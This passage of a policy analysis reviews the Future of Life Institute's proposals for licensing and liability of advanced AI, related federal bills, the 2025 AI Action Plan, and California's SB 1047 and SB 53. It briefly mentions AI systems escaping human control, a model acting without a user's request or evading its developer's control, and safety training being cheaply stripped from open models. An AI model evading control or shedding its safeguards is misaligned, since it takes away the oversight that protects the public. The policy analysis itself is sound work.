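FLI's staff wrote that their compute threshold would apply to fewer than ten existing systems, most of which had already shown some hazardous abilities. That count leaves out models that met only the other tests. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models that Meta published in April 2024 has only 8 billion, but Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Both would have needed a license because meeting any one test was enough, although neither came close to 10²⁵ operations.

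The figures are inconsistent. A conventional model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the compute threshold. FLI offered the figures as examples, and Congress could have raised two of them. As written, however, they would have extended the license requirement far beyond the few giant systems FLI had in mind, to models that small companies use every day.

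The number of models that meet the compute test has also grown. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, a year after FLI's paper. The total can only rise, because old models stay on the list. To limit licensing to the few most advanced systems, the authority would have to keep raising the threshold, and each increase would end oversight of some models that are as dangerous as they were the year before.

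### Who would pay for the harm?

FLI's liability rules would apply after a release, whether or not the model had a license. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A small software firm built the assistant on a general-purpose model, which it rents through a cloud company. The assistant tells a woman to take ten times the correct dose, and the damage to her kidneys costs her $2 million in treatment and lost earnings. What she would have to prove depends on the model behind the assistant:

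- *Above about 10²⁵ operations*, the developer would face strict liability. She would have to show that the advice caused her injury, but the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the model carefully.
- *Between about 10²³ and 10²⁵*, a court would presume that the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence of reasonable care, for example records of thorough tests on questions about doses. Normally the woman would have to prove carelessness, using documents that only the developer holds.
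- *For a specialised system*, such as software that only calculates doses, the existing law of the field would apply, in this case the rules on medical devices and malpractice.

Alder belongs in the top tier. Birch's compute puts it in the middle tier, but its place is less clear because FLI extended strict liability to systems "equivalent in capability" and referred there to its general approach of using several tests. A court could therefore argue that Birch's training data puts it in the top tier.

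The woman could also choose whom to sue. FLI wanted *joint and several liability*, under which each company in the chain is responsible to her for the full $2 million and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If she recovers everything from the model's developer and a court finds the software firm 70% responsible, the developer can claim $1.4 million back from the firm. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the developer bears that loss. FLI argued that an injured person could almost never work out which company was at fault, while the companies know how their parts fit together.

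FLI's 2024 recommendation on joint liability is fair to the victim, but it would make large developers liable for their customers' mistakes. They would probably respond by charging more or by refusing to serve small firms they could not vet. In 2023 FLI proposed joint liability only where the developer had "explicitly or implicitly authorized" the use. The 2024 recommendation drops this condition, and Congress would do well to restore it.

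The developer might still invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It could argue that the woman produced the answer by asking the question. No court had settled the point when FLI wrote in 2024. FLI asked Congress to amend the law's definitions so that the operator of an AI system counts as the provider of its output.

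Strict liability is the most open to dispute of these rules. American courts already apply it to *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting with explosives. These activities must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and they must not be in common use. FLI argued that building the most advanced AI meets both conditions. As evidence of the risk, it cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which about half gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. It also compared advanced AI to a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but would be severe. As for common use, only a handful of companies can afford to train such models, though very many people use them.

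However, courts normally limit strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the ordinary rules on careless driving apply. FLI's evidence is about catastrophes, not everyday accidents like a wrong dose. So unless Congress wrote a broader rule into the statute, the woman might have to prove negligence even against Alder's developer.

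Liability does little to deter a company from taking a small risk of a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets, because the company can lose no more than it owns. FLI was right to combine liability with a license, since only the license could prevent such a disaster beforehand.

### Objections to licensing

Andrew Ng had told the senators that licensing would protect large companies from competition. Others objected to any rule that requires developers to get permission first. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future, which wants faster AI development, wrote in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) that "permissionless" development is the key to American security and prosperity.

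FLI replied that small firms can't afford to train the systems under the strictest rules. That answers the objection for the compute threshold but not for the token threshold, which Birch's developer would cross at a small fraction of the cost. FLI also wanted public computing resources, so that university researchers and start-ups would not depend on the large companies. Those resources would help them build models but would not make a license quicker or cheaper to obtain.

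Opponents also argued that regulation would let China take the lead. In a talk that FAR.AI published as *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025), Mark Brakel called this an exaggeration and a lobbying tactic of companies such as DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. He complained that AI companies lobbied against rules that their own public warnings seemed to support. This is a reason to distrust the companies, but it does not answer their argument. If a license delayed American models by a year and no other country required one, foreign developers would gain some ground, so supporters of licensing need to argue that the added safety is worth it.

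The objection from developers of open-weight models is harder to answer. These developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. FLI wanted auditors to assume that users would remove the safety measures and retrain the model for new purposes, and to block publication if the result would be too dangerous. That assumption is sound, since researchers FLI cited had cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have copies.

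But FLI went further and wanted developers to take "all reasonable measures" to stop others from retraining their models for illegal activities, and to be liable if they didn't. A developer has almost no way to do this after publishing a model, so a cautious company would conclude that its only safe option was not to publish, even if the model had passed its audit. FLI also conceded that evidence in early 2024 suggested closed models gave would-be attackers about as much help as an internet search engine. Its case for restricting open models rested on what later ones would be able to do, which is a good reason to test each new model but a weak reason to make publication legally risky in general.

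Critics of compute thresholds say that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. FLI's staff partly agreed. They argued that no other objective number predicts a model's abilities as well before testing, but they were unsure whether the relationship would last. Developers have since improved models by letting them reason at length before answering, which doesn't add to the training compute. FLI's extra tests are of limited help, because parameters and tokens also measure what goes into a model. Only the benchmark test would measure what a model can do, and FLI named no benchmark or passing score. The compute threshold works best as an easy way to choose which models auditors examine, which is mostly how FLI's staff described it. Their liability tiers rely on it more heavily, since the number largely determines what the victim has to prove.

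### The federal bills FLI endorsed

By June 2024, no member of Congress had introduced a bill with FLI's whole design, so FLI supported existing bills that contained parts of it. It wanted changes to two of the three bills it named most clearly.

The ENFORCE Act would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems as it controls exports of advanced chips. FLI wanted to amend it so that publishing a model's weights counted as an export. Otherwise a company barred from selling a model to a foreign army could still post it online for the army to download. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 2024, before FLI endorsed it, but the full House never voted on it.

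The NO FAKES Act would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. FLI asked for clearer rules on when AI developers are liable for copies that people make with their models. Senators formally introduced the bill in July 2024 and again in April 2025, but neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025. FLI also supported the AI Labeling Act, without asking for changes. That bill would have required a clear and permanent notice on AI-generated content, but it expired without a vote when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

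FLI gave the labelling bill qualified support. In its own paper, FLI conceded that determined people can remove any label and that a label does nothing for the victim of a fake sexual image. It still thought labels worthwhile, because most users lack the skill to remove them and because a label naming the model would show victims whom to sue.

FLI also focused on the source of images in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which it ran in 2024 with its coalition of actors, women's groups and others. It wanted civil or criminal liability for every company that had made a deepfake possible, while most bills punished the person who made or shared it. Those companies included the developer of the model, the service that offered it to users, and any cloud company that knew about the abuse and did not cut off access. FLI argued that developers can stop misuse at the source, for example by refusing to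 train models for it, and that there are far fewer developers than services that offer their models. This argument is convincing for an app that exists to undress people in photographs, but less so for a general image model whose developer took sensible precautions that a few users got around. Under FLI's recommendation, the law would treat the two developers alike unless Congress added a defence for reasonable care.

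Two of FLI's statistics were weaker than they looked. It told senators that 96% of deepfakes are sexual, but the figure came from a 2019 report that predates modern image generators. Its claim that deepfake fraud rose 3,000% in 2023 came from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The campaign needed neither number, since nobody in Congress seriously disputed that fake sexual images cause harm.

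Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The act places no duties on the developers of the AI models, which FLI had sought and which distinguished its campaign from others.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

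By 2025 FLI faced a president who had promised to remove rules on AI. When his administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, Van Beek (2025) replied for FLI on 14 March with *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* and tailored it to the administration. The first heading is about protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI or a "rival authority". Van Beek also warned against ideological agendas in AI systems, proposed a council of religious leaders to advise the White House, and mentioned that Elon Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants.

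Some of the requests were as strict as anything FLI had proposed in 2023. Van Beek wanted to halt the development of systems that might escape human control, including any that could improve or copy themselves. Every advanced system would need an automatic off-switch that stopped it when it behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would also need a *dead-man's switch*, which shuts a machine down unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. He also wanted to ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion.

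Van Beek did not call for licensing of model releases, a central AI regulator or strict liability. A president cannot create these without Congress, but that only partly explains the omission, because he did ask the administration to work with Congress on other matters, such as penalties for manipulative AI. FLI probably judged that this White House would reject anything called licensing. Van Beek did use the word for hardware, proposing that large clusters of advanced chips should need a license continuously renewed by electronic signal and should stop working if they left an approved area.

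The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. The text, held in AGORA's database of AI laws as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), matches FLI's requests most closely on jobs. Van Beek had asked the Secretary of Labor to track how AI replaces workers, state by state. The plan sets up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor to regularly study AI's effect on employment, without committing to state-level figures. The administration also endorsed export controls on chips and location checks to enforce them, according to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. These measures cover part of what Van Beek wanted for hardware.

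FLI got less of what it wanted on security incidents. Van Beek wanted NIST to require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Action Plan includes federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, according to MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Van Beek also proposed a programme to protect whistleblowers, which depended on Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025, but it had not passed by the end of the year.

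On two other points, the administration went in the opposite direction from Van Beek's requests. He had asked for export controls on the most dangerous models, including open ones. The plan instead encourages open-weight models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a large company, and lets developers decide whether to publish. He had also asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, to act more firmly against the largest AI companies. The administration ordered a review of the commission's existing investigations to make sure they did not burden AI innovation.

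The White House's AI Action Plan does not halt uncontrollable systems or require an off-switch. The closest it comes is funding research on how to understand and control AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on government testing of the most powerful models for national security risks. Companies still had no duty to test their models. Michael Kleinman of FLI told Transformer that parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction" but that it was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control.

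Even the matches are weak evidence of FLI's influence, because many groups made similar requests and officials wanted several of these things anyway. A hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026) cites a White House count of more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and MacKenzie's group had itself proposed stronger export controls and help for workers.

### Federal proposals after the plan

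Two bipartisan Senate bills from autumn 2025 were closer to FLI's 2024 design than anything in the plan. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the bill (2025). It would give the Department of Energy, one of two places where FLI had suggested putting a regulator, 90 days to set up a programme to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*.

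Accounts of the bill differ on whether it amounts to a license. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as a system of testing and approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, which supports the bill, says developers must submit information before they can deploy a model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), also favourable, likewise treats disclosure as the condition. If the supporters are right, a developer could submit alarming information about a model and still release it. FLI's license would prevent this by requiring the developer to prove the model safe.

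The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley the same day, would let people bring product liability claims in federal court when an AI system harms them, as Tech Justice Law Project (2025) explained when it endorsed the bill. Treating AI as a product would settle a question that FLI had raised in 2024, since American law is generally stricter on makers of products than on providers of services. The bill would not need FLI's compute tiers, which makes it simpler for courts and fairer to victims of smaller models. The woman with the wrong dose would have the same kind of claim whether the assistant ran on Alder or on Birch.

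It is unclear whether FLI formally endorsed either bill. Legisletter lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the liability bill, the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act, lists only its introduction.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a working group on AI. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), FLI's president, Aguirre, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

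## What was California's SB 1047, and what did FLI do for it?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The California Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. FLI supported the bill, although it was milder than the licensing scheme FLI was urging on Congress at the time. Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and would have been held accountable for that decision afterwards.

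### What the final bill required

The duties in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to *covered models*, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

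Alder and Birch, the two invented models that needed a license under FLI's plan, both fall well short of these limits. Suppose a third model, Cedar, has 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, so training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer rents chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, gets 40% of that speed in practice and pays $2 an hour per chip. The run costs about $167 million, so SB 1047 applies. If the rental price halves, the run costs about $83 million and SB 1047 does not apply. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the cost test was meant to spare smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Within a few years, it would also have let developers build models as powerful as Cedar without being covered by the law.

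The main duties all concerned *critical harms*, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision and the same act by a person would have been a crime. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity. The woman who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would have gained little from SB 1047, since her injury is far from a critical harm and the bill gave individuals no new right to sue.

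Cedar's developer would have had these duties:

1. *Before training*, it secures the model against theft and misuse and makes sure it can shut down the training and every copy it controls. It also writes a safety and security protocol, which sets out how it will test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. An outsider must be able to tell from the protocol whether the company followed it. The company publishes a version without trade secrets, and the state Attorney General can ask for the full one.
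2. *Before any use beyond training and testing*, it assesses whether Cedar could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keeps records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It takes reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, it may not use or release Cedar.
3. *Within 30 days of first use or release*, its chief technology officer or someone more senior signs a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.
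4. *Every year*, it reviews the protocol and signs a new statement. From 2026 it also hires an independent auditor and publishes the auditor's report, again without the secrets.
5. *Within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident*, such as the theft of Cedar or Cedar acting on its own without a user's request, it tells the Attorney General.

The bill's ban on risky use covered a company's in-house use as well as use by the public, which closed a gap in FLI's own June 2024 plan. But no government body would have checked the company's risk assessment before a release. In a later lawsuit, a court could have considered how the company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, which would have been a low standard if the whole industry was careless.

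The bill also set rules for companies that rented out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to find out who the customer was and what the computing was for, and be able to shut the work down. The rules applied only to clusters with a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023. Cedar's developer could finish its run in three months on 40,000 of those chips, so the rules might not have applied to the cluster it used.

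The Attorney General could sue over a violation, but could collect the main penalty from a developer only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, about $17 million for Cedar, and 30% for later ones. Courts could also award damages and order a company to comply. The final text did not require harm or an imminent threat for a court order, which is the better tool for preventing a disaster. Brookings described a narrower power than the final text gave, under which the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

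The Attorney General would also have needed to learn of violations early, and employees were a likely source. The bill would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was violating the bill's requirements. It would also have protected employees who reported that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protections.

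### What the amendments removed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions of the bill on 5 and 20 June, 3 July, and 19 and 22 August 2024. The main changes were these:

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, or fine-tuned with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
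| Exemption | For models whose developer could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities | None | None |
| Independent audits | Optional | Required from 2028 | Required yearly from 2026 |
| Lying in a safety certificate | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, a new state office | The same office, under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no separate office |

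The June amendments removed an exemption from most of the bill's duties for developers who could show, before training, that their model would not have dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the committee's hearing on 18 June, partly agreed and proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee's changes also limited the shutdown duty for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled.

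The August amendments mostly favoured the companies. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have reviewed the companies' certificates and advised the Attorney General. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of the earlier "reasonable assurance". Brookings thought this probably meant less rigour but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the amendments also replaced a plan to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, with a plan for a report on how to build one. But they brought the audits forward by two years.

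Anthropic asked for the change in enforcement. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Hank Dempsey, who led its state and local policy, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July to propose that the bill hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of punishing them before any harm. When Wiener announced amendments in mid-August, he said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, and the company said it would review the new text. About a week later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amendments had made the bill much better and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

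Brookings thought the change Anthropic requested significantly weakened the bill, but the loss looks smaller in the bill's text. In the March and June versions, according to the committees' summaries, the Attorney General could seek court orders only after harm or an imminent threat, while the penalty had no such limit. The final text reversed this, so a company that neglected its protocol would no longer have faced a large fine if nothing went wrong, but a court could have ordered it to comply.

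### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though Wiener had weakened the bill between the two votes. His concessions may have kept other senators on his side.

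An override needs two thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The Legislature did not override the veto, and it had not overridden any governor's veto for more than forty years.

### What FLI did

In the California legislature, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a *sponsor* is usually an outside group that proposes the bill or helps the author write and pass it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, not FLI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for its hearing on 2 April, lists FLI among 38 other supporters, most of them AI safety groups and small technology companies.

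FLI's letter to the committee had more effect than its place on that list suggests, because the analysis quotes it at length three times. FLI asked for these changes:

- *Damage.* FLI wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and crimes by AI systems, which it thought developers could hardly assess in preliminary tests. The minimum stayed, although later versions also counted mass casualties.
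- *Audits.* FLI wanted the Frontier Model Division to audit developers itself or to certify independent auditors, because companies "should not be grading their own homework". The committee suggested that Wiener consider mandatory audits and cited FLI's proposal in support.
- *CalCompute.* FLI wanted limits on private donations to the public cluster, since the likely donors were companies that the bill would regulate. The June version still allowed private donations.

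The audits are the clearest sign of FLI's influence on the text. The Assembly committee made them mandatory in June, eleven weeks after the Senate analysis. Other groups, including Oakland Privacy, also wanted independent review, so FLI doesn't deserve all the credit. In August, FLI lost half of what it had asked for when amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and any plan for the state to approve auditors. Cedar's developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, under state regulations.

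Both committees also quoted the Pause letter as evidence of the danger. A legislator in Sacramento who read only the official analysis would have come across FLI's arguments, whereas FLI's principles had stayed out of the printed record of the July 2023 hearing in Washington. Neither analysis mentions testimony from FLI, but committee staff write the analyses before the hearing, which therefore would not show who spoke.

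FLI's public campaign came later. It published polling on the bill in July 2024, and most of its other known work fell in September, when only Newsom's decision remained. Aguirre told the Associated Press that counting operations was among the best available ways to measure AI models, at least for now. He also argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "for AI to be sustainable, it must be safe". About a week before the veto, FLI urged its readers to act, which was grassroots lobbying aimed at Newsom. FLI's newsletter issue *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* lists more than 43,000 subscribers but doesn't report how many of them wrote to the governor or lived in California. FLI also released two videos and a web page answering common questions about the bill.

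FLI later said that its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes was instrumental in supporting SB 1047, and there is some evidence for this. The newsletter names two of that campaign's partners, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, as supporters of the bill. Neither is on the support list that CalMatters reproduces from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, so they probably endorsed the bill after that committee considered it. FLI may well have recruited them, but Wiener and the three sponsors were also looking for allies.

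### The case against the bill

In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents, all industry groups. The Assembly Judiciary Committee later listed well over a hundred, including IBM, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Most of the others were start-ups, few of which could have afforded to train a covered model. Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and Meta registered concerns.

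Developers of open-weight models had the most to lose. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, opposed the bill because of its effect on these developers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Brookings thought this was partly a misreading, since the June text required a shutdown only for copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, but it acknowledged that another line in the definition of a shutdown mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The final text removed the ambiguity.

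Open-model developers had a better objection, about changes that other people make to a model. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned covered model unless the company that fine-tuned it had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, doubted that this was workable, noting that a model's behaviour can start to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while GPT-4's training had reportedly used 13 trillion. The final standard of reasonable care was less harsh, because it would not have required developers to guarantee anything. But Brookings pointed out that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities. The bill would therefore have discouraged developers from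 publishing such models, while leaving them free to publish models that stay harmless without their safeguards. That distinction seems reasonable if tests can reliably separate the two kinds of model.

Google argued more broadly that it was unreasonable to hold developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee or prevent. The final text partly met this objection by requiring reasonable care and covering only harms to which the model materially contributed.

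Other opponents thought the danger was imaginary. The industry group Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction", and wrote in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that California should not hamstring its leading industry "over a theoretical scenario". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, joined Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom and others in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The Senate committee replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures don't prove that the risk is real, but they make it hard for the industry's lobby to call it baseless.

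OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with other countries. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar point in April, citing President Biden's executive order as the standard to follow. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Wiener answered that a federal law would be "an uphill fight" and that California should lead in the meantime. The bill also gave way to any federal law that preempted it. Later events supported Wiener, as Trump rescinded Biden's order less than four months after the veto and Congress passed no general AI law in 2024 or 2025.

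Some of the opposition rested on false claims about the bill. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings explained that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have counted. Researchers at Caltech objected that developers would have to rule out every possible harm, but the text at that time said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Li and Chamber of Progress warned about the burden on small developers, who would have had no duties unless they spent many millions on a single model.

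Brookings was too hard on one critic, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm said that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost around $30 million at the price the bill assumed, so the firm's point was literally correct but mattered little to start-ups. Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August. Here, as with perjury and the shutdown duty, he changed the text in response to complaints that were at least partly mistaken, and many of the complainants still opposed the bill.

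### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, so that it would apply strict rules to a large model doing something trivial but not to a small one making important decisions in a hospital. This second objection is close to Ng's case for regulating applications instead of models.

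The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had raised the point about size in April, calling the definition both too broad and too narrow. The March version had partly addressed this by covering any model that performed as well as one above the threshold. The Senate committee found that test too vague because it didn't specify who would choose the benchmarks, and the test was gone by June. The cost test then narrowed the bill further. The Legislature's changes made the bill clearer and easier on small companies, but they also strengthened Newsom's objection.

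DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon provided an example when it released V3 in December 2024. The model did nearly as well as the leading American systems on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. Neither of SB 1047's thresholds would have covered it. But Newsom's point is a reason to regulate more models, and his veto left even the large ones without the bill's rules. The bill also did not imply that smaller models were safe, since it left all other laws in force.

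FLI replied the next day. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) said that the bill simply held the largest companies to "the voluntary commitments they have already made" to do basic safety testing. This is partly right. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and protect unreleased models from theft. They had not agreed to yearly audits of their compliance, signed statements to a prosecutor, a shutdown capability or penalties. A company can sincerely make a promise and still object to a state being able to sue over it, so Aguirre understated what the bill would have added.

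He also said the only reasonable interpretation of the "furious lobbying" was that the companies wanted to be accountable to no one. That doesn't fit Anthropic, which lobbied for changes and then told Newsom the bill was probably worth having, or the academics who worried about open models. FLI's headline, that Newsom had caved to "Big Tech", leaves out the several other AI bills he signed that month, on elections and the entertainment industry. Pressure from companies may still have influenced Newsom, since his veto message gives only the reasons he chose to publish.

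Aguirre's statement did not address the size of models. His remark to the Associated Press is a better answer to Newsom, because in it he defended the count of operations as one of the best measures available and acknowledged that this may change. The several tests that FLI proposed in June 2024 would have met much of Newsom's objection, but they would also have covered many more companies and probably drawn even stronger opposition. Newsom instead asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on new rules, and their report later helped to shape SB 53, the narrower bill that he signed in 2025.

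## Which state bills did FLI back after the SB 1047 veto?

FLI supported California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower safety bill than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener introduced both bills. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 with a new partner, the Secure AI Project.

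The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed FLI as one of more than 50 registered supporters of SB 53 in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. To present the arguments in favour, the committee quoted a long letter from Anthropic and nothing from FLI. A Senate committee had quoted FLI three times on SB 1047, so FLI's influence on the text of SB 53 is harder to trace than it was for SB 1047.

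### What SB 53 requires

The experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto published their report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. The group noted that tobacco companies had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and it wanted AI companies to disclose what they know about the risks of their models. Wiener built SB 53 around that idea.

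AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition has no cost test, so Cedar, the invented model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, stays covered however cheap computing becomes. The count includes operations the developer uses to improve a model after the original training run, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it.

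Most duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If Cedar's developer earns $2 billion a year, it has these duties:

1. *Framework.* It publishes a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, when it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow this framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
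2. *Release.* With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.
3. *In-house use.* Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models.
4. *Incidents.* It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it tells a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
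5. *Staff.* It may not silence or punish safety employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. It must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

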